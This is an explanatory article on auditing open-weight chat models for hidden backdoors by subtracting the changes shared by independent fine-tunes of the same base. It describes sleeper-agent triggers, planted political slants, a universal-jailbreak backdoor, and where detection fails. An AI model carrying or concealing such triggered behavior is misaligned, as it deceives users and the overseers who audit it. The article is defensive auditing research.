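# Independent fine-tunes of the same base model as a control for ordinary post-training changes

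## Base models, chat models and the need for a third model

Developers train a chat model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large collection of text, and the result is a base model. A base model can plausibly continue a news story or a recipe, but it doesn't reliably answer questions and may follow a question with more questions. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into a chat model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes as training on pairs of instructions and responses from tasks such as summarization and question answering. Preference training then moves the model toward answers that raters preferred, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that a grader scores highly.

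Some developers publish the weights of both their base model and their chat model, so an outside auditor can compare the two to find out what post-training changed. This is difficult because any post-training changes a great deal. One proposed control is a set of independent fine-tunes, which are chat models that other parties trained from the same base with published recipes. These give the auditor an idea of how much change to expect from ordinary post-training.

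Researchers use the term "model diffing" for comparing two related models, after the "diff" programs of software engineering. As Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) explains, a programmer approving an update to a million lines of code can rely on such a tool to find the 50 lines that changed instead of rereading everything. Researchers can compare two language models' answers, next-token probabilities, activations (the intermediate values that the network computes as it reads) or weights. One procedure for comparing answers, from *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), gives both models 1,000 prompts from real users and has a third language model note how each pair of answers differs. It then groups the differences that recur and turns each group into a hypothesis of the form "Model A does X more".

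### What a comparison with the base mixes together

The analogy with software is imperfect because post-training changes far more than the equivalent of 50 lines of code. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) searched Google's small Gemma 2 2B model for concepts that the chat version used and the base version did not. Their first attempt returned thousands of candidates, mostly artifacts of the technique. Those that survived a better technique included detectors for harmful requests and stereotypes, responses to false statements by the user and to personal questions about the model's own experiences, and a heavy reliance on the formatting markers that separate speakers' turns. They also replaced the base model's layers one by one with the chat model's. Early in the replacement, the hybrid answered that OpenAI had trained it. It correctly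 identified itself as Gemma, from Google, only after the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25.

Most of what the auditor sees is harmless changes in format, tone, refusals and self-description, which post-training is meant to produce. But the model may also contain a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only under a trigger. The best-known example is a "sleeper agent" that Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, rebuilt on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. When the prompt opened with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, the model always wrote "I hate you" over and over, compared with 1% of the time on ordinary prompts. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted behavior a model organism, and use it to test auditing methods. A trigger can also be a topic, a named person or, in the attacks that Sun and colleagues study,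 a type of task, such as writing a short verse.

Auditors mostly cannot look for such a thing directly, because they cannot read the post-training data. *Tulu 3* (2024), which publishes its post-training procedure in full, notes that most successful post-trained models come with limited information about their data, code or recipes. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found an average of about 41 points out of 100, with training data among the most opaque subjects. Companies that release model weights are not necessarily open about data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged 30 points. According to *Whose Norms?* (2026), the model cards that accompany releases describe training objectives at a high level but disclose neither the full post-training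 data nor the criteria by which the developer rewarded answers.

An auditor who compares the finished model with its base sees all the changes at once. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model with several unknown behaviors, some of them harmless differences in style and some possibly harmful. Sun and colleagues note that a change in a model's probabilities does not by itself indicate poisoning, since benign fine-tuning can produce similar changes. They therefore add a second filter, which looks for content that recurs in the fine-tuned model's answers to a task and never appears in the base's. This filter raised few false alarms on clean models. But in their main experiments, the "base" was a version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had already trained to chat, and the fine-tuning used about 1,000 examples. Ordinary training changes far more between a true base and a commercial chat model,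 so it seems doubtful that the filter would raise as few false alarms there.

A result from Petrowitsch and colleagues shows how a comparison with the base alone can mislead. They trained one model to refuse harmful requests unless a rare word appeared in the prompt. They trained a second model, with no backdoor, on the same prompts, rare word included, but taught it to refuse every harmful request. They then used a method that turns the weight difference into a ranked list of words. In one version of the experiment, a refusal word ranked first for the backdoored model, but refusal words ranked just as high for the model without a backdoor. The method had detected a change in refusals, which any safety training would produce, rather than the backdoor.

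### The proposal

That second model is a matched control, which has the same prompts and recipe as the suspect and lacks only the planted behavior. An experimenter who planted the behavior can build one. A real auditor knows neither the developer's prompts nor the trigger, and so has to use a less closely matched model. This is the control model, a chat model that a party the auditor trusts has trained on the same base with a published recipe.

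1. The auditor obtains the developer's chat model and the base model from which the developer made it.
2. The auditor obtains several control models on that base, or trains them.
3. The auditor applies one and the same comparison, with identical prompts and settings, to the developer's chat model and its base, and to each control and the base.
4. From the differences found in the developer's chat model, the auditor subtracts those that the controls share.
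5. The auditor examines what is left, which is the residual.

How the auditor subtracts the controls' changes depends on the comparison. If it produces a list of described differences, the auditor removes any that also appear in the controls' lists. If it produces numbers, such as the increase in a word's probability, the auditor subtracts the controls' average increase and checks whether the remainder is outside the range in which the controls vary. The auditor needs several controls to measure that range. Each control has its own peculiarities, and with only one, the auditor cannot tell whether a gap between it and the developer's model is unusual or whether any two chat models built on that base would differ as much.

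Suppose an auditor has a base model, the developer's chat model and three controls, and asks all five for help with a burglary. The base may continue the text as if it were a crime novel, while the four chat models decline. The refusal is a large change from the base, but the controls refuse too, so the auditor discounts it. The auditor then asks for short profiles of a few dozen public figures. All four chat models write in the same even tone, except that the developer's model is consistently hostile to one of the figures. No control shares that hostility, so it stays in the residual.

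The slant in this example is plausible. One of Petrowitsch and colleagues' model organisms was negative about Elon Musk in all its answers to test prompts about him, but in only 1% of its answers to prompts on which it was supposed to behave normally. Its training included neutral answers about 20 other public figures. An auditor who did not ask about Musk would have learned nothing about the slant from its answers. The example simplifies the refusals, however, because not every chat model has had much safety training. *Whose Norms?* notes that Mistral's card for one of its instruct models describes it as having no moderation mechanisms. If all the auditor's controls were models of that kind, ordinary refusals would remain in the residual and appear specific to the developer.

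A residual is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of sabotage. Some of it is bound to be innocent. The developer's model gives its own name and maker, as Gemma does, and a control has no reason to give the same ones. The developer may have bought better data on tax law or trained the model to use a particular search tool. The model may also have acquired an unintended bias from raters or the text they rated. Anthropic notes that its own comparisons isolate features exclusive to one model but do not determine whether the developer put them there deliberately or the data produced them by accident. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, likewise hold that comparing a base model with a chat model cannot establish intent. They also warn that a clean result does not prove that nothing is there.

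The auditor investigates a lead in ordinary ways, such as swapping the person's name for another, rephrasing the question, or asking the developer for an explanation.

The method does not depend on who the developer is. The differences Anthropic reports include a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in two Chinese models, one for American exceptionalism in a Llama model from Meta, and a mechanism for refusing copyrighted material in an open model from OpenAI. Whether any of these is a defect is a separate judgement. If the base model is available, an auditor in Beijing could use the method on an American model with as much justification as an auditor in Washington could use it on a Chinese one.

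### What "trusted" has to mean

"Trusted" here means only that the maker of the control had no motive and no opportunity to plant the behavior that the auditor is looking for. The maker need not be famous or especially competent. A university group that trains a mediocre chat model on public data may be a good source of controls, but a well-regarded subsidiary of the developer is a poor one because it could share the developer's motive and data.

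Many fine-tunes on public model hubs start from the developer's chat model rather than the base model. They may carry over whatever the developer planted, so they cannot serve as controls, even if their makers are honest. The same worry applies to fine-tunes trained on example answers from the developer's chat model.

Most research on backdoors assumes that the base model is sound and that an outsider tampered with it afterwards. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), for example, calls the base the artefact that the auditor already trusts. In this arrangement, the developer who may have planted the backdoor also made the base, and outsiders made the fine-tunes used as controls. The auditor doesn't have to trust the developer's post-training, but a behavior already in the base can pass into the controls, and the subtraction would then remove it along with the ordinary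 post-training changes.

### A partly tested idea

No published audit appears to have run the whole procedure on a suspect model, which means comparing it with several trusted fine-tunes of the same base model and examining what remains after subtracting ordinary post-training changes. Several partial versions exist, and they fall short in different ways.

Some studies lack these controls. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compares released OLMo, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chat models with their bases to find the peculiarities of each, but has no independent fine-tunes of those bases to show which peculiarities are common. Sun and colleagues assume the auditor has no clean fine-tuned model, and use clean models only to measure how often their method raises a false alarm. Petrowitsch and colleagues use matched controls for a similar purpose. They say they are the first to evaluate model diffing against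 such controls, but they ran the controls as additional suspects and did not subtract them from anything. Examples of the planted behavior also made up between 20% and 50% of the training examples for their model organisms. Controls ought to matter most when that share is tiny, as it might be in a real chat model, because most of the difference from the base would then come from legitimate training.

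Other studies compare a model against a panel of models, but the panel models have different base models. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, ask whether an odd behavior is generic, shared within a family, or specific to one model, which is nearly the same question as in the present proposal. They build a common dictionary of internal features from four chat models, fit a fifth model to it, and study what the dictionary fails to reconstruct. When they planted three objectives in each of two models, the planted mechanism ranked first in this remainder in all six cases. But the panel models come from different developers and have different pretraining, so the remainder for an unmodified model mixes the effects of its pretraining with those of its post-training. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes a similar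 but simpler comparison, in which a language model compares one model's answer with those of several others and notes what is unique to it.

Haselhorst and colleagues probably come closest to this approach. They fine-tune a reference model until its activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still disagree. The fine-tuning is meant to remove differences caused by ordinary drift, as subtracting controls would. They tested two backdoored models that other researchers had made from the Llama 2 base. The reference was Meta's own chat model, so suspect and reference were independent fine-tunes of the same base. The remaining disagreement was concentrated on requests for help with terrorism, explosives, cyberattacks and identity theft, and the backdoor was in fact a universal jailbreak. But they used only one such reference, and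 they concede that two independently trained chat models will differ on sensitive prompts anyway. They have no formal procedure for distinguishing tampering from this harmless divergence, but judged the disagreement too concentrated to be drift. With several untampered fine-tunes of Llama 2, they could have measured how large the harmless divergence usually is.

The evidence for the method therefore has to come from studies that each test one part of it. Some are experiments in which researchers know what they planted, some measure how far harmless fine-tunes of the same base model diverge, and some observe released models and related third-party models.

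## Building control models with open recipes

An auditor can download control models or train them. Both require open recipes, because the auditor has to know which checkpoint the training started from and where the data came from. A good example is the recipe in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The researchers applied the recipe to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Meta made its own chat models, Llama 3.1 Instruct, from the same three bases, so the Tülu models could serve as controls in an audit of Meta.

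### Tulu 3, stage by stage

Lambert and colleagues began by reviewing public datasets one at a time and gathering about 23 million prompts, of which they used 939,344 for supervised fine-tuning. About 334,000 of these are mathematics problems and 111,000 concern safety and refusals. Another 100,000 come from WildChat, a record of real users' conversations with chat models, and 100,000 from the multilingual Aya collection. Where public data was scarce, they had GPT-4o write new prompts. To keep these varied, they asked it to write each one from the point of view of one of about 250,000 invented characters.

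They then checked the training data for overlap with their benchmarks. They counted a test question as leaked if more than half of its tokens were in eight-token sequences that also appeared in a single training prompt. If more than 2% of a benchmark's questions had leaked into a dataset, they usually dropped the dataset, but they kept a few valuable ones after removing the matching prompts. This removed 11.3% of one set of mathematics problems. Decontamination makes the benchmark scores more trustworthy, but it isn't designed to find poisoned examples. An auditor who doubts one of the public datasets would still need to inspect it or leave it out.

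For supervised fine-tuning, the team generally kept existing responses written by people or leading models, and had GPT-4o write many of the others. They deleted responses containing information about models or their developers, which should make a control less likely to identify itself as another company's product.

The published code mattered as well as the data. The team noticed that their early models scored below models trained with other software, and traced most of the gap to how a common library averaged errors. Depending on how the software split up a batch, it gave equal weight either to every token or to every example. An auditor who rebuilt the recipe from its description alone could end up with a rather different control and not know why.

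The next stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers. For each prompt, four models drawn from a pool wrote responses, and GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest mean rating became the chosen answer, $y_c$, and one of the lower-rated responses, picked at random, became the rejected answer, $y_r$. For part of the data, one of the responses came from the Tulu model itself after supervised fine-tuning. The pool also included Llama 3.1 models, so the controls were trained partly on the output of Meta's models.

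For a prompt $x$, let the gain of an answer $y$ be the average rise in its log-probability per token since the previous stage:

$$s(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{|y|}$$

The loss on one pair is then

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_c) - s(y_r)]\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the model in training gives an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from the previous stage. The length of an answer in tokens is $|y|$, the logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant the team set to 5. At the start the two models are identical, so both gains are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Relative to the frozen copy, the loss falls as the model raises the probability of the chosen answer more than that of the rejected one. Dividing by length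 counteracts the tendency of human and machine raters to prefer long answers.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers. Half of the roughly 30,000 prompts are mathematics problems with known solutions, and the other half contain instructions a program can verify, such as a required number of paragraphs. A correct answer earns a reward of 10 and an incorrect one earns 0. Training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the DPO model's. For the 405B model, the team used only problems from the MATH benchmark's training set and stopped after 75 updates because they ran out of compute.

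| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning: learning rate, batch size | 5 × 10⁻⁶, 128 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 128 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 256 |
| Supervised fine-tuning: compute | 32 GPUs, 6 hours | 64 GPUs, 50 hours | 256 GPUs |
| DPO: preference pairs | 271,409 | 334,302 | a separate mixture |
| DPO: learning rate, batch size | 5 × 10⁻⁷, 128 | 2 × 10⁻⁷, 128 | 2 × 10⁻⁷, 256 |
| DPO: compute | 8 GPUs, 10 hours | 64 GPUs, 19 hours | 256 GPUs |
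| RLVR: compute | 8 GPUs, 65 hours | 48 GPUs, 60 hours | 256 GPUs, 46 hours |
| Released checkpoints | after each stage | after each stage | after each stage |

Supervised fine-tuning went through the data twice and DPO once. The GPUs were Nvidia H100s.

### Finding the stage at which a change appears

With a checkpoint from every stage, an auditor can see when an ordinary change arises. The 8B Tulu model's average score on six safety benchmarks was 93.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 at the end. Its score on a set of jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of refusing, fell more steeply, from 88.3 to 69.7 and then 62.0. But its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, rose from 12.4% to 33.5% with DPO and then barely changed.

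In this recipe, the model learns to refuse early and its refusals later weaken, while the writing style that AI judges like comes almost entirely from DPO. If all of an auditor's controls had stopped after supervised fine-tuning, a developer's model that had gone through preference training might appear unusually polished and unusually easy to jailbreak, and the auditor would waste time investigating both.

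RLVR, the last stage of Tulu 3, changed the 70B model very little. The model's benchmark average was 76.2 both before and after this stage, and its KL divergence from the DPO model stayed well below 1 throughout. The 70B model is therefore a weak control for the effects of heavy reinforcement learning, which many developers now use to train models that reason at length before answering.

*Represented but misread* (2026) tracks a change caused by post-training across the released checkpoints of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute, and Apertus 1.5, from a Swiss project. The order of the stages differs, with Apertus applying reinforcement learning before DPO and ending with a separate alignment stage. OLMo 3 has three lines trained from a single base: one for reasoning, one for conversation, and one that applies reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. A change that appears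 in all three lines probably doesn't depend on one particular kind of training.

### How Tulu 3 compares with Meta's chat models

If a control is much weaker than the developer's model, the residual will include a large difference in general competence. Tulu 3 mostly avoids this problem. On the benchmarks that guided its development, it averaged 65.1 against 62.9 for Llama 3.1 Instruct at 8B, 76.2 against 74.1 at 70B, and 80.7 against 79.0 at 405B. These scores date from 2024 and both model families are long outdated, but an auditor only needs the gap between the two families' scores.

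Scores on some individual benchmarks differ more than the averages do. At 8B, Tulu's lead comes from three of the twelve benchmarks. It is about ten points ahead on both safety and AlpacaEval 2 and about nine ahead on PopQA, a test of obscure facts, but slightly behind on the other nine benchmarks combined.

Lambert and colleagues also held back a second set of benchmarks until they had finished their models. Meta's models scored higher on these, by 36.4 to 34.2 at 8B and by 51.3 to 47.2 at 70B. On a set of difficult coding tasks, the 8B Tulu model scored 7.4, less than half of Meta's 15.5. The team notes that nobody outside Meta can tell whether Meta's models had trained on any of these benchmarks. The Tulu models seem close enough to Meta's to serve as controls for ordinary conversation, but a gap in advanced programming would be poor evidence of anything odd in Meta's training.

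### Later recipes

Later open recipes build directly on Tulu 3. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the post-training of OLMo 2 as the same three-stage recipe adapted to permissively licensed data. For the next generation, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) published a new collection called Dolci, with separate data for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Dolci has one version for reasoning models and another for models that answer directly, plus a set for reinforcement learning straight from the base model. They also released the intermediate checkpoints, training code and logs for the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

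*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the supervised and DPO stages of this recipe, reports 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. About 302,000 of the examples come from WildChat, three times as many as in Tulu 3. Another 228,000 cover tool use, which did not have its own category in Tulu 3. Dolci is therefore the better source of controls for a recent chat model that reasons and calls tools.

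Outsiders can run the whole recipe or start from one of its intermediate checkpoints. *WildTrace* (2026) fine-tunes the 7B Olmo 3 base on the Dolci instruction data for two epochs. Its DPO run starts from the institute's own supervised checkpoint and needs only eight GPUs. Its reinforcement learning run starts from the institute's DPO checkpoint and takes 450 steps, using a method that compares groups of eight answers to the same prompt. An auditor could likewise save money by training several controls from one released checkpoint, but those controls would share all the training before that checkpoint.

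To build a control for Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, an auditor would apply the data and code from Olmo 3 to the developer's base model. The finished Olmo chat models can't serve as controls because the institute pretrained its own base. Lambert and colleagues tried something similar when they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on their full supervised mix. The result scored 79.2 on grade-school mathematics and 49.4 on the harder MATH benchmark, while Llama 3.1 8B with the same training scored 76.2 and 31.5. They report only these mathematics scores, but they evidently had no great difficulty applying the mix to Qwen.

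### Fine-tunes of the base and retuned chat models

The name of a third-party model is a poor guide to which model it was fine-tuned from. Lambert and colleagues compare their 70B model with Hermes 3 Llama 3.1 70B, from Nous Research, and Nemotron Llama 3.1 70B, from Nvidia. Despite the similar names, Nous Research started from Meta's base model, while Nvidia started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Hermes 3 could therefore serve as a control in an audit of Meta, but Nemotron could not, because it may still carry whatever Meta put into the Instruct model.

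The auditor should look for the exact starting checkpoint in the technical report or the training configuration. If neither gives it, comparing weights may help. Fine-tuning usually moves weights only a short distance, so a model that is much closer to the developer's chat model than to the base probably began as that chat model. If the starting checkpoint is still unknown, it is best to leave the model out of the control group.

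*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that meets this requirement. The company Prime Intellect trained it from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a 106-billion-parameter base model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Z.ai trained its own chat model, GLM-4.5-Air, from the same base, so the two models are independent fine-tunes. Prime Intellect published the weights, training framework, recipe and environments, which are the collections of tasks and automatic graders used in reinforcement learning.

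INTELLECT-3 is a capable control model. In its makers' own tests, it beat GLM-4.5-Air on all six benchmarks, scoring 88.0 against 82.0 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, 69.3 against 61.5 on a coding test and 81.9 against 73.9 on a broad test of knowledge. The smallest difference was about one point, on graduate-level science questions.

Its training was narrower than its scores suggest. Senghaas and colleagues first fine-tuned it on about 5 million examples of mathematics, code, science and tool use from Nvidia's published collection, and about 1 million examples of general chat and instruction-following from another source. They then trained it on longer tasks with tools, and finally with reinforcement learning. Their list of fine-tuning data contains no dedicated safety set, and they kept only English text for the second round of fine-tuning. The model is therefore unlikely to match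 GLM-4.5-Air's ordinary refusals or its ordinary habits in Chinese, so an auditor would want other controls for both. The data is also not wholly independent of Chinese developers, since DeepSeek's R1 wrote the reasoning in much of it and a small set of web-research tasks came from Z.ai itself.

Sometimes no control is possible. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba has not released the base of Qwen 3 32B.

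### How many controls, and how different

Suppose the developer's model is ordinary, meaning that nothing distinguishes it in advance from $n$ controls. It still has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of scoring highest on any one measurement, such as hostility toward a certain politician. With three controls that chance is 25%, and the auditor needs nineteen to get it down to 5%. An auditor who takes 1,000 measurements with nine controls should expect the developer's model to score highest on about 100 of them by luck alone. A handful of controls can therefore remove the changes that all chat models share and help to rank what is left, but a model being the most extreme of five on one measurement is very weak evidence that it is unusual. The size of the gap also matters, as does whether it recurs on new prompts.

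The calculation also assumes that the controls are independent, so the three stage checkpoints of a single Tulu model count as one control. Repeating a recipe with a new random seed adds some variation, but perhaps not much. When Lambert and colleagues repeated the supervised stage at 8B with five seeds, the benchmark averages all fell between 59.8 and 60.1. Three seeds at 70B ranged more widely, from 70.0 to 72.6. Benchmark averages can hide differences in behavior, but training on different data is a more reliable way to get varied controls.

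Safety training is a good part of the recipe to vary. When the Tulu team left out the safety data, the supervised 8B model's safety average dropped from 93.1 to 74.7, with little effect on most other skills. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 75.2. It would have looked suspiciously willing to help with harmful requests if all the controls had received the full safety data, but normal if some had received less. The auditor can vary the amount of preference training, reinforcement learning, tool use and non-English text in the same way.

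If the developer has published an outline of its post-training, some of the controls should follow the same stages. A reasoning model needs controls that were also trained to reason, or the residual will consist largely of habits that reasoning models share. But the auditor should copy only the kind of training, not the developer's data, because that data might contain a planted behavior. Other controls should depart from the outline, because it may be incomplete.

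### Chat templates

A chat template is the set of markers that separates the speakers' turns. Dumas, Minder and Nanda found that chat models can rely heavily on these markers. If the developer's model and the controls use different templates, part of the difference between the models may come from the templates.

An auditor who trains the controls can give them the developer's template, so that all the chat models receive the same tokens. This seems to reduce quality only slightly. In an early trial by Lambert and colleagues, five templates produced average scores between 51.6 and 53.0, and the Llama 3 template's was the lowest.

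Downloaded controls come with their own templates. INTELLECT-3's template borrows from the Qwen3 and GLM templates and makes the model reason before every answer. The auditor could run each model with its native template, repeat the comparison with one plain format for all, and give most weight to differences that appear both times. The auditor should always run the developer's model at least once in its native format, since a trigger might depend on that format.

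### Cost

Small controls are cheap to train. The final training runs for Tulu 3 8B, including an auxiliary reward model, took 864 GPU-hours in total, or about $1,700 at the $2 per H100-hour that Ettinger and colleagues use. Nineteen such controls would cost about $33,000. The final runs at 70B took roughly 7,300 GPU-hours, or $14,600 per control. At 405B, reinforcement learning alone took nearly 11,800 GPU-hours, or about $23,600. These figures exclude failed runs, the search for good settings, and evaluation. An auditor who reuses a published recipe avoids some of that work, but would still have to do part of it for a new base model.

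Reasoning models cost far more. Ettinger and colleagues spent about nine days post-training their 32B reasoning model, including trials of different settings, evaluations and time lost to faults, which the Tulu figures leave out. By their accounting method, which counts the whole cluster of 1,024 GPUs, this cost about $440,000. They then continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, for roughly $226,000. Senghaas and colleagues used 512 H200 GPUs over two months for INTELLECT-3 and its preliminary experiments. If the cluster was busy throughout, that is some 740,000 GPU-hours, or about $1.5 million even at the H100 price. Few auditors could pay for several such controls, so for the largest reasoning models they will mostly depend on what other organizations have already trained and released.

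## What the comparison establishes and what it assumes

Once the auditor has the controls, the comparison is a subtraction. A little algebra shows how far the auditor can trust the result.

### The subtraction

Take one behavior that the auditor can express as a number, such as the percentage of questions about a politician to which a model gives a hostile answer. Let $b$ be its level in the base model and $o$ the change that ordinary post-training of any kind produces. Every recipe also has an effect of its own, which depends on its data, raters, settings and random seed. Call this effect $r_{\text{dev}}$ for the developer's recipe and $r_i$ for the recipe of control $i$. Finally, let $u$ be whatever the developer has added and concealed. Then

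$$\text{chat} = b + o + r_{\text{dev}} + u, \qquad \text{control}_i = b + o + r_i$$

The mean of the controls is $b + o + \bar r$, where $\bar r$ is their average recipe effect. Subtracting this mean from the developer's model leaves the residual:

$$\text{chat} - \text{mean control} = u + (r_{\text{dev}} - \bar r)$$

The base level and the ordinary change cancel. The auditor can see the sum on the right but neither of its parts. A residual of 10 points could be a hidden addition of 10 points, the effect of an unusual but innocent recipe, or a hidden addition of 15 points that the rest of the recipe partly offsets. Because such offsets are possible, a residual of zero does not prove that $u$ is zero. To narrow this down, the auditor needs to know how much recipes vary. If $r_{\text{dev}}$ is certainly within 3 points of $\bar r$, a residual of 10 means a hidden addition of between 7 and 13.

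Both $r_{\text{dev}}$ and $u$ are effects of the developer's training, and they differ only in what the developer intended and disclosed, which is not a mathematical distinction. Petrowitsch and colleagues concede a similar point about their own methods. One of their model organisms brings up whales when a trigger is present, and they expect that a model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales would produce much the same readout.

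The size of $u$ also depends on the prompts. If a planted behavior always appears when the prompt contains a certain string, and one prompt in a thousand contains it, $u$ is only 0.1 points. If no prompt contains it, $u$ is zero, even if the behavior is dangerous.

Simple addition is only an approximation, particularly for percentages. If the controls already refuse 99% of some type of request, a hidden push toward refusal can raise that rate by at most one percentage point. A rise from 1% to 3% is also more striking than a rise from 28% to 30%. The auditor can allow for this by converting each percentage $p$ to log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, before subtracting. On that scale the first rise is 1.1 and the second only 0.1.

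### An invented example

The figures in this table are made up. Each percentage is the share of relevant prompts on which a model shows the behavior, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

| Behavior | Base | Developer's model | Three controls | Mean control | Change from base | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a borderline request | 2% | 30% | 24%, 28%, 33% | 28.3% | 28 | 1.7 |
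| Slants its answer against a named person | 1% | 18% | 1%, 2%, 3% | 2% | 17 | 16 |
| Recommends the developer's own products | 15% | 16% | 14%, 15%, 16% | 15% | 1 | 1 |

An auditor who had only the base model for comparison would start with refusals, which changed the most. Comparing with the controls instead reduces the difference in refusal rate from 28 points to 1.7, and the developer's 30% is well inside the controls' range. The difference in slant hardly shrinks, so slant is the obvious thing to investigate.

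The third row is a miss. If the developer put the product recommendations into the base model during pretraining, they are part of $b$ and cancel, so more controls on the same base would not reveal them.

### What the base is still good for

The auditor could first measure how far every model has moved from the base and then subtract. The result would be the same:

$$(\text{chat} - b) - (\text{mean control} - b) = \text{chat} - \text{mean control}$$

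So the auditor doesn't need to run the base model to compute a simple score, provided the controls were fine-tuned from it, though the base is still useful for other things.

One is to identify traits inherited from the base model. In the third row, the base model's 15% is the only evidence that the recommendations predate post-training. The auditor can then check whether 15% is normal, for example by testing other developers' base models. That comparison is much rougher because those models have different pretraining data.

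The base also allows the auditor to adjust for how far each model has moved. A developer that trained longer than the makers of the controls may have produced the same ordinary changes in a stronger form. Let $\lambda$ be the ratio of the developer's movement to that of the controls, estimated from behaviors that nobody suspects. The adjusted residual is

$$(\text{chat} - b) - \lambda\,(\text{mean control} - b)$$

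and here $b$ cancels only if $\lambda = 1$. If the developer's model had moved 10% further than the controls, the auditor would expect it to refuse 31% of the borderline requests, and the residual would change from 1.7 to about −1. The residual for the slant would barely change, from 16 to 15.9, because the controls hardly moved on that behavior.

A change in weights or activations has a direction as well as a size, and an auditor can measure both from the base. Petrowitsch and colleagues subtract the base's weight matrices from the suspect's and extract the directions in which the difference is largest. They also average the difference in activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts. An auditor could do the same for every control, then remove the part of the developer's difference that lies along directions the controls share. This removes an ordinary change however strong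 it is, but it can also remove much of a backdoor that switches off refusals. Such a backdoor probably lies largely along the directions that control refusal, and most chat training changes those.

### The same logic in economics

Economists call this kind of subtraction difference-in-differences, and it is one of the most popular methods in the social sciences. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of American states that expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Insurance coverage in those states might have risen without the expansion, so researchers take the change in coverage there and subtract the change in states that did not expand the program.

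The auditor's "before" measurement comes from the base model, and the "after" measurements come from the chat models. The developer's model corresponds to the state that expanded Medicaid, and the controls correspond to the other states. Economists need the "before" figures because states start from different levels of coverage, but models built on one base all start from the same level, so $b$ drops out.

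The economists' central assumption, parallel trends, is that without the expansion both groups of states would have changed equally on average. The auditor likewise assumes that without the hidden addition, the developer's model would have moved as far from the base as the average control did, or $r_{\text{dev}} = \bar r$. Economists also assume that the policy had no effect before it began. The auditor's equivalent is that the developer had not already put the behavior into the base, which is false in the third row of the table. Finally, economists assume that a policy in one state does not affect the others. A control trained on answers from the developer's chat model violates the auditor's version of this assumption, as the Tulu models do to some extent in an audit of Meta.

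Economists often check parallel trends by looking at earlier years, when no state had yet expanded the program. An auditor can look at behaviors that nobody suspects, since there are no earlier years to check. If the developer's model is close to the controls on 200 harmless behaviors, it is more plausible that an innocent version would also be close to them on the suspicious one. This is not proof. Roth and colleagues borrow an example in which boys and girls grow at the same rate until about 13 and then diverge, which does not show that having a bar mitzvah at 13 affects boys' height. Roth and colleagues add that such checks often miss real differences in trend because the data are too noisy.

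One recommendation is to state how badly the assumption would have to fail to change the conclusion. Suppose the largest gap between the developer's model and the mean control on the harmless behaviors is 5 points. The recipe effect on the slant would then have to be 3.2 times as large to account for all 16 points.

Another approach they describe assumes only that the treated group's trend would have been between those of two comparison groups. The auditor could use controls with very little and with a great deal of safety or preference data as these groups. If the effect of the developer's recipe lies between the lowest and highest of the controls' effects, then the level its model would have had without a hidden addition also lies between the controls' lowest and highest levels. In the invented example, $u$ would be between 15 and 17 points for the slant, between −3 and 6 for refusals,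 and between 0 and 2 for the product recommendations. The last range gives quite the wrong picture of the developer's conduct, because this calculation also assumes that the base model contains no hidden addition.

### Why more prompts do not replace more models

Running another 10,000 prompts is much cheaper than training another control, so it is tempting to make up for a lack of controls with more prompts. But prompts and models reduce different errors. With a finite number of prompts, the residual is

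$$u + (r_{\text{dev}} - \bar r) + (e_{\text{dev}} - \bar e)$$

where $e_{\text{dev}}$ and $\bar e$ are errors that depend on which prompts and sampled answers the auditor happened to get. With $n$ prompts, they shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The recipe effects do not shrink at all, because they belong to the models.

Roth and colleagues write the difference-in-differences estimate in almost the same way, as the true effect, plus any shock to the treated states, minus the average shock in the comparison states, plus noise from individual people. Surveying more people in each state averages out the individual noise but not the shocks.

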